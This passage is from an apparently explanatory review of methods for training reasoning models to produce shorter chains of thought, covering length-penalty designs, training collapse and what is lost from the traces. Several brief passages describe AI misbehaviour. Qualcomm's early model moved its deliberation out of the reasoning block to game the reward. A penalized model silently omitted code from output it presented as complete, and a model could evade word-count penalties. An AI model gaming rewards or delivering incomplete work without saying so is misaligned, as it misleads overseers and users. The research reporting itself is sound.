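where *shortest* and *longest* are the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts on the problem. A correct rollout received *λ* as a bonus or penalty, and a wrong one received *λ* only when it was negative. A long wrong answer therefore scored worse than a short wrong one. Kimi's developers switched this reward on only after a phase of ordinary reinforcement learning, and warned that using it earlier harmed training.

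Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the warning in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* by applying Kimi's reward from the first step of training. On a set of logic puzzles, the trained model's responses shrank to 33 tokens and it averaged 9%, compared with 79% after training without a length reward. In one of the mathematics settings, it scored 0% with 9 tokens. A model that is just starting to learn gets most answers wrong, and it can raise its reward much more easily by writing less than by solving the problem.

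To isolate the effect of wrong answers, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers and varied the weight of a separate length term for wrong answers. The runs at weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 all collapsed. Even at 0.01, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8%. With no length term for wrong answers, one run ended at 84.4% with 59% fewer tokens, but another that differed only in random seed collapsed to 59.6%. They conclude that collapse is inevitable when training penalizes the length of wrong answers, and a matter of chance when it penalizes only the length of correct ones.

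The experiment doesn't support such a sharp distinction. All three runs collapsed in one case and one of two in the other, a small difference that could easily come from the random seeds. The paper's explanation of the collapse also depends on long wrong answers losing the most reward, but the reward as printed penalizes short wrong answers most. According to the explanation, scores grow without limit when all rollouts have nearly the same length, but dividing by the standard deviation keeps them bounded. For a group of two, the paper's own calculation gives scores of exactly +1 and −1.

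A narrower point still holds, and it agrees with Arora and Zanette's. If a model gives two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens, their scores after the division are +1 and −1, the same as for answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. A difference of one token then pushes the model towards shorter answers as hard as a difference of 9,000. The same thing can happen among correct answers, which would explain why the run without a penalty on wrong answers collapsed too.

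### Penalties that wait or adjust

Several designs try to prevent collapse by changing when the penalty applies or how strong it is. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, the later version of the study that tested Kimi's reward, call theirs a lazy penalty. It keeps Kimi's formula for *λ* but adds three conditions:

- Only correct rollouts receive the length reward, and *shortest* and *longest* now refer to correct rollouts only.
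- A rollout within a set distance of the shortest correct one, 200 tokens in the logic experiments, gets the full 0.5. The model gains nothing by trimming the last few words.
- The length reward switches off whenever the accuracy of the current batch is more than a set margin, such as 5 percentage points, below the best batch so far.

For the four correct rollouts in the earlier example, the length rewards would be 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, the longest rollout still gets 0.5 in total, more than a wrong answer. If accuracy dropped in a later batch, all four would get the same reward, and the model could go back to long reasoning without losing reward.

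On the logic puzzles, a 7B model trained with the lazy penalty averaged 93%, 14 points more than the model trained without a length reward, and its responses were 40% shorter. On mathematics, the reported reduction was 33% with no loss of accuracy. Both reductions are averages over all the steps of training, so they mainly measure how much less text the model generated during training. The finished logic model's responses shortened by more, from 2,632 tokens to 535. The 33% comes from the best of three mathematics settings. The reductions in the other two were 12% and 21%, calculated from figures in the earlier version of the paper.

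That version also reports results for rival rewards in the same settings, which allows a fair comparison of how they behave from the start of a long training run. On the logic puzzles, Arora and Zanette's reward averaged 68%, compared with 79% for ordinary training and 76% for ThinkPrune, which withholds the reward from answers over a length limit. In the mathematics setting with the 33% reduction, the averages over five tests were 35.5% for Arora and Zanette's reward, 45.8% for ThinkPrune, 47.2% for ordinary training and 48.0% for the lazy penalty. Arora and Zanette designed their reward for a short final phase on models that already reasoned well, so this test is harsher than their own. The lower scores suggest that their good results depended partly on stopping after 100 steps.

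LEASH, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, starts from a target length instead. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the reward is

reward = (+1 or −1) − *λ* × max(0, length/target − 1)

with the result never allowed to go below −1 or above +1. With a target of 4,000 tokens and *λ* at 0.1, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens is 50% over and earns 0.95. An answer under the target loses nothing, but it gains nothing either, so the model has no reason to keep shrinking once it fits. The lower bound has a side effect that matters in light of the collapses. A wrong answer already sits at −1, so its length can't cost it anything, and in practice only correct answers pay the penalty.

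The multiplier *λ* changes during training. After each step, LEASH calculates the fraction by which the average response length exceeds the target, multiplies it by a small step size and adds the result to *λ*. If responses average 8,000 tokens against a target of 4,000 and the step size is 0.005, *λ* rises from 0.1 to 0.105. When the average drops below the target, *λ* falls. This is a standard method for optimizing one quantity while holding another to a limit, and it means the developer doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty.

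Li, Ma and colleagues compared it with a fixed *λ* on four sets of competition problems:

| Model and target | Fixed *λ* | Adjusting *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 tokens | −1.6 points, 58% shorter | +0.8 points, 63% shorter |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 tokens | −2.1 points, 18% shorter | −1.0 points, 26% shorter |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 tokens | −5.7 points, 38% shorter | −5.5 points, 38% shorter |

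The adjusting multiplier helped in the first two cases and made almost no difference in the third. The paper's abstract reports an average reduction of 60%, but this holds only for the small model. The stronger Qwen3 model had less reasoning to spare, and its score fell another four and a half points when the target was lowered from 12,000 to 8,000 tokens.

LEASH adjusts *λ* based on length alone, so *λ* keeps rising while responses are over the target, even if accuracy falls. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty based on accuracy, raising it while the model stays as accurate as a reference level and lowering it when accuracy drops. Lee and colleagues combine both ideas in ACOER. It gives a bonus only to correct answers that are short relative to a running average of recent correct answers' lengths, and it reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. On MATH-500, ACOER cut tokens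 by 62% while keeping accuracy about the same.

### A hard limit

All these formulas may be more elaborate than necessary. The simplest length penalty is truncation, which gives zero reward to any answer that runs past a fixed limit and the normal reward to any answer within it. ThinkPrune works this way, lowering the limit in stages from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048, according to *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025). In earlier work, truncation usually reduced accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argue in *DLER* (2025) that the rest of the training algorithm caused the loss. They made three fixes to it and used a limit of 4,000 tokens.

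The first fix changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Early in training, the length limit cuts off many good solutions and gives them zero reward, which makes the rewards within a group noisy and their standard deviation unreliable. DLER still subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 problems. On AIME 2024, accuracy under ordinary GRPO kept falling as responses got shorter. With the batch-wide standard deviation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher for about the same number of tokens.

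The second concerns clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. A token beyond the limit contributes nothing to the update. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that the clipped tokens made up only about 1% of the total but included many words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", where the reasoning can change direction. Clipping them made the model settle too early on a narrow set of responses. DLER raises the upper limit so that these tokens still contribute to the update.

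The third deals with problems that teach the model nothing. At the start, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because the rollouts were too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40% of problems, and these easy problems shortened the model's responses to around 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. DLER discards both kinds of problem and samples others until the batch is full. With this change, responses shrank quickly at first, then grew again towards the limit as the model took on harder problems.

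On five mathematics tests, the 7B model distilled from R1 went from an average of 7,747 tokens per response to 2,405. Its accuracy rose on all five, though only from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. Liu, Dong and colleagues then put other length penalties into the same repaired algorithm. None gave higher accuracy than truncation at the same length; they only struck a different balance between accuracy and length. This is good evidence that the choice of formula matters less than many papers proposing formulas imply. Training with truncation also takes less compute, since the software can stop a rollout at the limit.

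The recipe worked less well on a stronger model. The responses of Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B became more than 50% shorter, but its score on AIME 2024 dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training problems being too easy for the model. They recovered the loss by merging the trained model with the original. They kept the largest quarter of the changes that training had made to the parameters, scaled them to 70% of their size, and added them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% with 46% fewer tokens.

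### Penalizing steps instead of whole traces

Every design so far judges a rollout by its total length. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SwAP, a method meant to penalize the wasteful parts. SwAP cuts a trace into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, it measures how likely the model would be to give the correct answer at that point, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The step's gain, *g*, is the rise in that average.

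If a correct rollout is longer than the median correct rollout on the same problem, it incurs a total penalty of

*P* = (length − median) / median

SwAP then divides *P* among the steps, giving each one a share proportional to e^(−*g*/*τ*), where *τ* controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose a rollout has three steps and 3,000 tokens, and the median is 2,000 tokens, so *P* is 0.5. If the steps have gains of 2, 0 and 0, and *τ* is 1, the first step's share is about 0.03 and the other two get about 0.23 each. Steps that raise the probability of the answer above its previous best also earn a reward. The method combines these step scores with GRPO's usual score for a correct answer, and ignores the step scores when the final answer is wrong.

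The ablations, which are versions of the method with one part removed or changed, are more informative than the headline result. Li, Li and colleagues ran them all on the 1.5B model distilled from R1, with five mathematics tests:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole trace, no step scores | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
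| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SwAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Aiming the length penalty at low-gain steps saved about 1,200 more tokens than spreading it evenly, with the same accuracy, which supports the main idea. But most of the improvement in accuracy, 4.8 of the 5.7 points, came from further training with the step rewards, without any length penalty. Many papers compare their shortened model with the original and report shorter reasoning and better results, so readers can easily conclude that the model improved because it wrote less. Comparing the shortened model with one trained the same way but without the penalty shows how much of the improvement had nothing to do with length.

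SwAP's step scores can also be weighted too heavily. Accuracy on AIME fell steeply when Li, Li and colleagues gave them more than about 0.4 of the weight of the outcome score. SwAP can also undervalue useful checks. In the orange problem, the check in line 5 comes after the model has already written 39, so it would add almost nothing to the probability of answering 39, and SwAP would score it much like the pointless repeat in line 6. Checks are useful in rollouts where the first answer was wrong, and that benefit can't be measured on a rollout that was right all along.

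ARLCP, the method in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, goes after the words that introduce a re-check. It extends Arora and Zanette's formula with a second penalty:

reward = *correct* × (1 − *a*₁ × sigmoid(*z* for reflection words) − *a*₂ × sigmoid(*z* for length))

The first *z* compares the number of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in a rollout with the number in correct rollouts on the same problem. The two weights have a fixed sum, and the split between them depends on how many such words the rollout contains, which Yu and colleagues use as a rough sign of how difficult the problem was for the model. On five mathematics tests, the 1.5B model's output became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, while the 7B model's output became 35% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. On the same tests, Arora and Zanette's method shortened the 1.5B model's output by 58%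 but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points.

Yu and colleagues justify the penalty partly by observing that wrong answers on AIME contain more reflection words than correct ones. Hard problems would produce this correlation even if reflection did no harm. Because the penalty counts words, a model could also avoid it by dropping words like "wait" but continuing to re-check, though the accompanying length penalty limits how much re-checking it could do.

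### Comparing the methods

The papers mostly use different models and tests, so their headline percentages don't belong in one ranking. Four of them do report results for the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same test, AIME 2024:

| Method | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, *a* = 0.2 | 32.0% → 28.3% | 16,067 → 10,429 |
| LEASH | 31.4% → 30.4% | 16,722 → 6,779 |
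| SwAP | 26.7% → 33.9% | 12,571 → 4,915 |
| DLER | 29.8% → 34.4% | 16,916 → 3,551 |

DLER looks best, with the shortest responses and the highest accuracy, but the "before" figures are a reason for some caution. They all describe the same untouched model, yet its accuracy varies by more than five points between papers and its average response length by more than 4,000 tokens. These gaps must come from differences in how each team ran the test, and they are as large as many of the improvements. The amount of training also differed, from 100 steps for Arora and Zanette to 623 for SwAP. The table still supports the modest conclusion that training can remove well over half of this small model's tokens without an obvious loss on hard problems. The Qwen3 and Nemotron results suggest that less can be cut from stronger models' reasoning without such a loss.

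### Deliberation that moves into the answer

A model can also satisfy a length penalty without reasoning less. Reasoning models write their chain of thought in a marked block and then give the answer outside it. The chipmaker Qualcomm trained a 7B model to reason briefly enough to run on a phone. The Decoder's *Qualcomm shrinks AI reasoning chains by 2.4x to fit thinking models* reports that an early version learned to close its reasoning block and then continue deliberating in the answer. The reasoning was shorter by the reward's measure, but the user would have waited just as long.

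This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Qualcomm changed the reward to count the length of the whole response, and the model stopped. Responses then became 2.4 times shorter on average and up to 8 times shorter on some tasks, with accuracy largely intact, according to the company. The response to one algebra problem went from 3,118 tokens to 810. Qualcomm's paper, *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), says the final reward, which multiplies the score by a length factor, made the reductions come from shorter reasoning and not from formatting tricks.

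Deliberation can also leak into answers when the reasoning block has no length penalty. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a model with separate thinking and non-thinking modes, where the non-thinking mode is supposed to answer directly but deliberated anyway. The developers added a penalty, modelled on ARLCP, that reduces the reward for a correct answer in three stages as the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" grows. Near the end of training, the average mathematics rollout contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The developers did not apply the penalty to mathematics and reasoning tasks in thinking mode, where such words may be part of the reasoning.

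## What disappears from the reasoning when it is trained to be shorter?

Arora and Zanette asked the 7B model distilled from R1 what 1 + 1 is. Its chain of thought ran to more than a page and went through apples, fingers, the number line, Python, Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms, tally marks and Euclid, reaching 2 every time. After training to shorten its reasoning, with *a* = 0.4, the model wrote three sentences that identified the two numbers, stated that they would be added, and gave the sum.

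In this easy case, training removed a page of filler but still left some in place, since the first two of the three remaining sentences only restate the question. On harder problems, training might also remove steps that the model needed, so researchers have to label what is in the traces before and after training.

### Less checking and a little less filler

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, trained the same 7B model with a reward that pulls the length of every rollout towards that of the shortest correct one. Responses to mathematics problems became 62% shorter on average. Yi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sort the text of traces from the original and trained models into five categories. They calculated what share of the tokens each category took up on MATH, a collection of competition problems:

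| Category | What it contains | Change in share |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal reasoning | Steps that reappear in the final solution | +15.6 |
| Productive elaboration and calculation | Work that supports those steps | +6.8 |
| Exploring alternatives | Attempts at other approaches | −3.9 |
| Verification and self-correction | Checks and corrections of earlier results | −14.1 |
| Non-substantive statements | Filler, redundant comments, trivial rephrasing | −4.8 |

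The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points. Shares of a whole add up to 100%, so gains and losses in points must cancel out, and these do to within 0.4. Relative changes would not need to cancel out.

A category of reasoning can take up a larger share of a shorter trace and still contain fewer tokens. If the MATH traces also shrank by 62%, a category would need about 2.6 times its old share to keep the same number of tokens. Pivotal reasoning gained 15.6 percentage points, so the model wrote at least as much of it as before only if its original share was below about 10%. If that share was 25%, a 4,000-token trace would have gone from 1,000 tokens of pivotal reasoning to roughly 600. The traces became denser, but the model may well have cut or condensed some of the important steps too.

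Verification lost almost three times as many points as filler. Some of the lost verification must have been pointless, since reasoning models often re-check settled results. But the category covers every kind of check, so line 5 of the orange problem (the useful check) and line 6 (the repeat) would both count as verification.

The labels are also poorly defined. The judge's instructions, as the paper prints them, define only four categories, and the names don't match the definitions. The definition of filler appears under the heading "Verification & Explanation", and verification has no definition of its own. Later instructions use the category names from the results, so Gemini may still have applied the labels as the researchers intended. If it didn't, some of the lost "verification" was filler. The two are hard to tell apart anyway. The paper's example of a non-substantive statement is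 a remark that the model may be confusing two angles and should try another way, which could equally be the start of a correction.

Yi and colleagues also took a measurement that doesn't depend on these categories. They had the judge find where the correct answer first appeared in each trace, then calculated how much of the output came after it. On four sets of mathematics problems, that share fell by 15% to 20%, probably in percentage points again. So part of what disappeared was output after the correct answer, which earlier research had identified as the main waste. But the comparison used only problems that both models solved, so it would miss any case in which the trained model skipped a check and got the answer wrong.

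### Counting "wait"

Arora and Zanette counted how often their models backtracked, or abandoned a line of reasoning and returned to an earlier point. The average per MATH-500 answer fell from 19.14 to 6.39, a 67% drop. A shorter answer would contain fewer backtracks even if the model reasoned the same way. For example, a 4,000-token trace with 20 backtracks and a 1,200-token trace with six both have five per 1,000 tokens.

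The strongest penalty, *a* = 0.4, shortened MATH-500 answers by 57% for the 7B model and by 68% for the 1.5B model. If the counts come from one of those models, the shorter text explains most, and possibly all, of the drop.

In a two-week project in early 2026, two researchers used Arora and Zanette's penalty to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model on mathematics problems. They measured how often each model wrote "wait" per token. The rate fell on the training problems, so backtracking shrank faster than the rest of the text. This is probably because the penalty favors the shortest correct rollout on a problem, which usually had a lower rate of "wait" than the longest one.

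The result did not clearly extend to other questions. The same researchers tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, after adding a hint towards one of the options. When the models followed the hint, they wrote "wait" at about the same rate whether or not their training had included the penalty. Among short responses, the penalized model wrote it more often per token than the original model.

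The researchers found this confusing, but there is a plausible explanation. The original model probably wrote short responses mainly to questions that were easy for it. The penalized model also writes short responses to difficult questions, and some of its hesitation remains in them. If so, comparing responses of equal length is also misleading, because more of the penalized model's short responses are to difficult questions.

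*ExpThink* (2026), which describes another reinforcement learning method for shortening reasoning, offers a clearer case of backtracking falling faster than length. It counts nine expressions of hesitation, including "but", "wait" and "alternatively". Their total fell by 78.8%, while the number of reasoning steps (blocks of text separated by blank lines) fell by 63.1%, from 218 to 81 per trace. There were therefore about 43% fewer of these expressions per step. Average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Counts of such words are only a rough guide to how much checking remains, and "but" is also an ordinary conjunction.

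### Scores outside the training problems

A check that rarely changes the answer to a familiar mathematics problem may matter more elsewhere. Yi and colleagues tested their 7B model on tasks outside its training data, along with the original model and the one that Arora and Zanette had trained at *a* = 0.4:

| Test | Original | ShorterBetter | Arora and Zanette's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA (word problems) | 83.3%, 3,442 tokens | 85.4%, 980 tokens | 78.8%, 1,350 tokens |
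| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.3%, 1,528 tokens | 68.6%, 567 tokens | 69.3%, 891 tokens |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 68.3%, 2,126 tokens | 63.1%, 535 tokens | 62.1%, 798 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.6%, 8,683 tokens | 49.5%, 5,228 tokens | 49.7%, 7,589 tokens |
| MBPP (short programs) | 65.9%, 2,928 tokens | 63.2%, 1,055 tokens | 60.7%, 2,113 tokens |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 85.4%, 3,841 tokens | 79.9%, 1,318 tokens | 86.6%, 2,601 tokens |

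Responses got shorter on every test, so the training clearly shortens them on other subjects too. The accuracy results are more mixed. Yi and colleagues report an average accuracy change of −0.48 points for ShorterBetter outside its training data, but that average covers only the first four rows of the table. Including the two sets of short programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, brings it to about −1.7 points. Their 1.5B model lost more on those two sets, 6.8 points on MBPP and 9.2 on HumanEval, though it matched the original model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench with half the tokens.

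Each model answered each question once, so small differences may be noise. On HumanEval, the 7B model solved nine fewer of the 164 problems. The drop on BIG-Bench Hard is more convincing because scores fell by five to six points with both methods.

Both methods also improved MMLU scores, perhaps because the long reasoning had been lowering them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, scored 76.0% on MMLU with 269 tokens per answer, well ahead of all three reasoning models.

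*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of how training for brevity carries over to other domains. Its models were also trained to be brief on mathematics alone, and they wrote less on science questions, commonsense reasoning, code and tasks with long inputs, with minimal loss of accuracy. The paper concludes that redundant self-checking and continuing past the answer are the same habits in every domain. The shorter responses in the table are consistent with that, but judging by the scores on BIG-Bench Hard and HumanEval, losing those habits may hurt accuracy more in some domains than in others.

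### Work the model stops doing

An average score doesn't show how a model fails after it is trained to reason more briefly. The study that measured the rate of "wait" also included a close examination of a few tasks to see whether a length penalty makes a model take shortcuts.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was asked how many spelling errors there were in a text of about 2,500 tokens containing a single misspelling, "independant". Over 100 attempts, the original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps of training at *a* = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it considered whole paragraphs at a time and concluded there were no errors.

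A ten-point gap with 100 attempts per model is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the test used only one text. It also compared the penalized model only with the original, not with one trained the same way without the penalty, so other effects of training could have contributed to the gap.

The model chose the quicker method at the start of its chain of thought, before it had written anything repetitive, so the penalty had affected its plan for the whole task. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking every word. Training had changed its default method, but it could still do the slower check.

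The second task was refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. The model received the code for a class (a bundle of related functions, called methods) and had to turn one method into a standalone function, then return the complete working code. The researchers sampled 50 attempts per task from the version of Qwen3-4B whose reasoning they had shortened most, which was trained for 100 steps at *a* = 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6. On two of the tasks, it was significantly less accurate than the original model and one trained without a penalty. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been, leaving out the methods that came after it.

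None of the missing methods needed any changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully. They took this to mean that the model still completes the essential part of the task and only leaves out code that already exists. This fairly describes what the model can do, but a user who asked for the complete code and pasted the result over the old file would still lose part of the program.

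The chain of thought contained no mention of leaving out methods, so a language model judge that read it couldn't tell they would be missing. A person reviewing the work would have to check the code itself.

The third test examined refusals, using 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. The researchers separated soft refusals, which give an explanation, from hard ones, which are short and strict. The penalty made hard refusals more common in all three models. Based on the reported standard errors, the increases were roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the 7B model distilled from R1 and 3 for the Nvidia model. Soft refusals became rarer. How often the models complied changed only slightly, and in no consistent direction, so the main change was that fewer refusals included an explanation.

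The researchers also checked for side effects in everyday use by giving 100 real user requests to Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. A judge compared the answers and found very similar levels of confident false claims, confusion and hostile tone, and similar problems with giving too much or too little information. With 100 requests, this test would catch a large change in factual accuracy but could easily miss a small one. Neither this project nor Yi and colleagues reported on how well the models' confidence matches how often they are right (calibration), which would be worth knowing about models that check their work less.

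Overall, the researchers found no critically bad side effects. They tested small models and picked the spelling and refactoring examples for close study, so the results show that shortcuts can happen but not how common they are.

### How selective the cutting is

If training cut needed and unneeded text alike, accuracy should fall sharply. Experiments by Lee and Yu, who removed or compressed steps in finished solutions, support this. Pruning steps at random lowered accuracy much more than pruning the steps their method selected, when the overall reduction was similar. Even in solutions written by people, the method marked about half the steps as ones that could be shortened.

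*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) chooses which reasoning steps to cut by their entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the words it was writing. It reports that 80% of the low-entropy steps can be cut without any loss of accuracy. The text shrinks by less than that percentage suggests. On high-school history questions, QwQ-32B kept its accuracy of 92.83% at the most aggressive setting, labelled 90%, but its traces lost only about 20% of their tokens. Less could be cut without losing accuracy on college medicine questions, so how much text is expendable also depends on the subject.

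Training can go wrong in the same way as random pruning. When Li and colleagues tested a version of SwAP that applied the same fixed penalty to every step, accuracy on AIME fell severely. Most of the methods that keep their accuracy must therefore cut more selectively. They also account for the problem's difficulty. On MATH-500, *ExpThink* saved about 1,767 tokens per response at the easiest level and 4,740 at the hardest, though the saving at the hardest level was proportionally smaller because those responses were much longer.

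Training a model to reason more briefly can still remove some needed steps. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) found a small number of MATH-500 problems that the original model solved but the trained model got wrong, because training had removed a useful intermediate step. On other problems, the trained model corrected the original's mistakes. It also used its chain of thought mainly for planning and did the arithmetic in the final answer, much as Qualcomm's early version moved its deliberation there.

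A length penalty discourages filler, but it also discourages sound checks that happen to find no mistake. Training selects for text that earned reward on the training problems, which is only loosely related to whether the text was circular or empty.

It is still unclear how much useful checking is lost. Researchers could test this directly by planting a mistake early in a chain of thought, having both the original model and the one trained to reason more briefly continue from it, and counting how often each catches the mistake.

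## Are shorter chains of thought more often correct?

Researchers disagree on whether longer reasoning is more or less likely to be correct. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) tests both token count and its negative as predictors of accuracy, because earlier work supports both views.

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three comparisons. Long and short traces can be compared across different problems, across several attempts by one model at the same problem, or across models trained to reason at different lengths. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

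### Different problems

Hard problems take more reasoning, and models get more of them wrong. This alone makes short traces look better, even if length does no harm. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts of each of these kinds:

| Problems | Length of attempt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens | 95% |
| Easy | 2,000 tokens | 97% |
| Hard | 8,000 tokens | 40% |
| Hard | 12,000 tokens | 50% |

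Longer attempts are more often correct on both the easy problems and the hard ones. But when all 400 attempts are pooled, the correct ones average about 4,300 tokens and the wrong ones about 9,200. Attempts of 2,000 tokens or fewer are right 96% of the time, and longer ones only 45%. A reader who saw only the pooled figures would wrongly conclude that this model does better when it writes less. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

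The numbers are invented, but real pooled data look similar. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models solving puzzles, higher token counts went with lower accuracy. The study attributes this mainly to difficulty, since harder puzzles need more steps. Token count was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with the study's measure of how efficiently the reasoning was organized.

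Difficulty can mislead researchers in the same way when they use a subtler measure than length. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scores responses by how confident the model was in the tokens it wrote. Across five models, longer responses had lower scores, and responses with higher scores were more often right. Difficulty could explain both results if hard problems made a model less confident, more long-winded and less accurate. The link between score and accuracy was also weak, as the highest correlation, 0.37, accounts for only about 13% of the variation in correctness.

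### Several attempts at one problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Overthink it* with four open reasoning models. Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers then scored only the answer with the shortest chain of thought, only the one with the longest, or one picked at random. The questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, another student mathematics competition, with 30 problems each, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are the averages for mathematics:

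| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4%, 7,083 tokens | 47.7%, 12,270 tokens | 28.9%, 19,098 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0%, 5,791 tokens | 55.5%, 11,218 tokens | 37.8%, 19,233 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1%, 10,109 tokens | 68.9%, 14,685 tokens | 56.7%, 21,867 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3%, 12,750 tokens | 78.2%, 18,954 tokens | 58.9%, 24,615 tokens |

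The shortest answer was correct more often than the longest in all 16 combinations of model and test, but more often than a randomly chosen one in only 12. So the evidence against unusually long traces is stronger than the evidence for the very shortest. Hassid and colleagues left out attempts that didn't finish within 32,768 tokens, because many were stuck in loops. Counting them as wrong would have made the longest answers look even worse, so leaving them out doesn't explain the result.

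They also divided the problems into thirds by how often each model solved them. On the hardest third of the mathematics problems, the Nemotron model's correct answers averaged 12,400 tokens and its wrong ones 16,800. But those correct answers were longer than its wrong answers to the easiest third, which averaged 11,100 tokens, so an answer's length is little evidence of whether it is correct unless we also know how hard the problem was.

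The pattern did not hold on the hardest third of the science questions. There, correct and wrong answers were equally long for DeepSeek-R1, and correct answers were slightly longer for the other three models. The models got most of these multiple-choice questions wrong, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

*Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. On AIME 2025, longer answers were more likely to be wrong in 72% of the problems to which the model gave both right and wrong answers. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the longer answers did worse on at most 21 of them. Huang and colleagues, who argued that models implicitly know when to stop, cite the 72% figure.

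Training may explain part of the correlation between shorter chains of thought and correct answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was trained with a smaller reward for long correct answers, which pushed it to be brief when it was right. The length bias in the original GRPO formula could produce the same correlation in other models, even if extra reasoning doesn't cause mistakes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also sorted the AIME 2025 problems into four levels of difficulty and compared accuracy across response lengths within the two hardest. Accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. On the second-hardest level, however, most models were most accurate at about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, not with their shortest responses. Each level contains only seven or eight problems, and these still differ in difficulty, so this analysis controls for difficulty less well than the 72% comparison does.

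None of these results shows that shortening a particular long trace would have improved it. Models write more when they have trouble finding a solution. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a geometry problem. In six, it finds a pair of similar triangles early on and reaches the correct answer in 5,000 tokens. In the other four, it doesn't find them, tries coordinates, makes an algebra mistake and gives a wrong answer after 15,000 tokens. Every short attempt is right and every long one is wrong, but stopping the long ones at 5,000 tokens would leave them unfinished, with no answer.

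The correlation is still useful for choosing between attempts. Hassid and colleagues used it in a method called short-m@k, which starts *k* attempts in parallel, stops the rest once *m* have finished, and takes a majority vote among the finished ones. With *m* = 3, it beat a vote among all *k* attempts at every amount of compute and was up to 33% faster. With *m* = 1, it did well when little compute was available, but for three of the four models, voting among all *k* attempts overtook it as compute increased. The method saves time by abandoning long attempts, without making the model solve the problem in fewer steps.

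### What goes wrong in the long attempts

If length is mainly a symptom, something else about a trace should predict mistakes better. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked for it in ten reasoning models. They collected 16 traces per question for 300 competition mathematics problems and the GPQA-Diamond questions, and measured three things about each trace:

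- its length;
- its review ratio, the share of the text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work;
- its failed-step fraction, the share of steps that belong to approaches the model tried and then abandoned.

To find the failed steps, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph and mark the abandoned branches. They then compared each trace only with other traces for the same question, by subtracting that question's average from each measurement.

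For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often right. The link was clearest on hard problems. On easy ones, some of the DeepSeek models did slightly better when they wrote or reviewed more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unlike most models, was more often right on mathematics when it reviewed more. Penalizing review could therefore lower accuracy in some models but not others.

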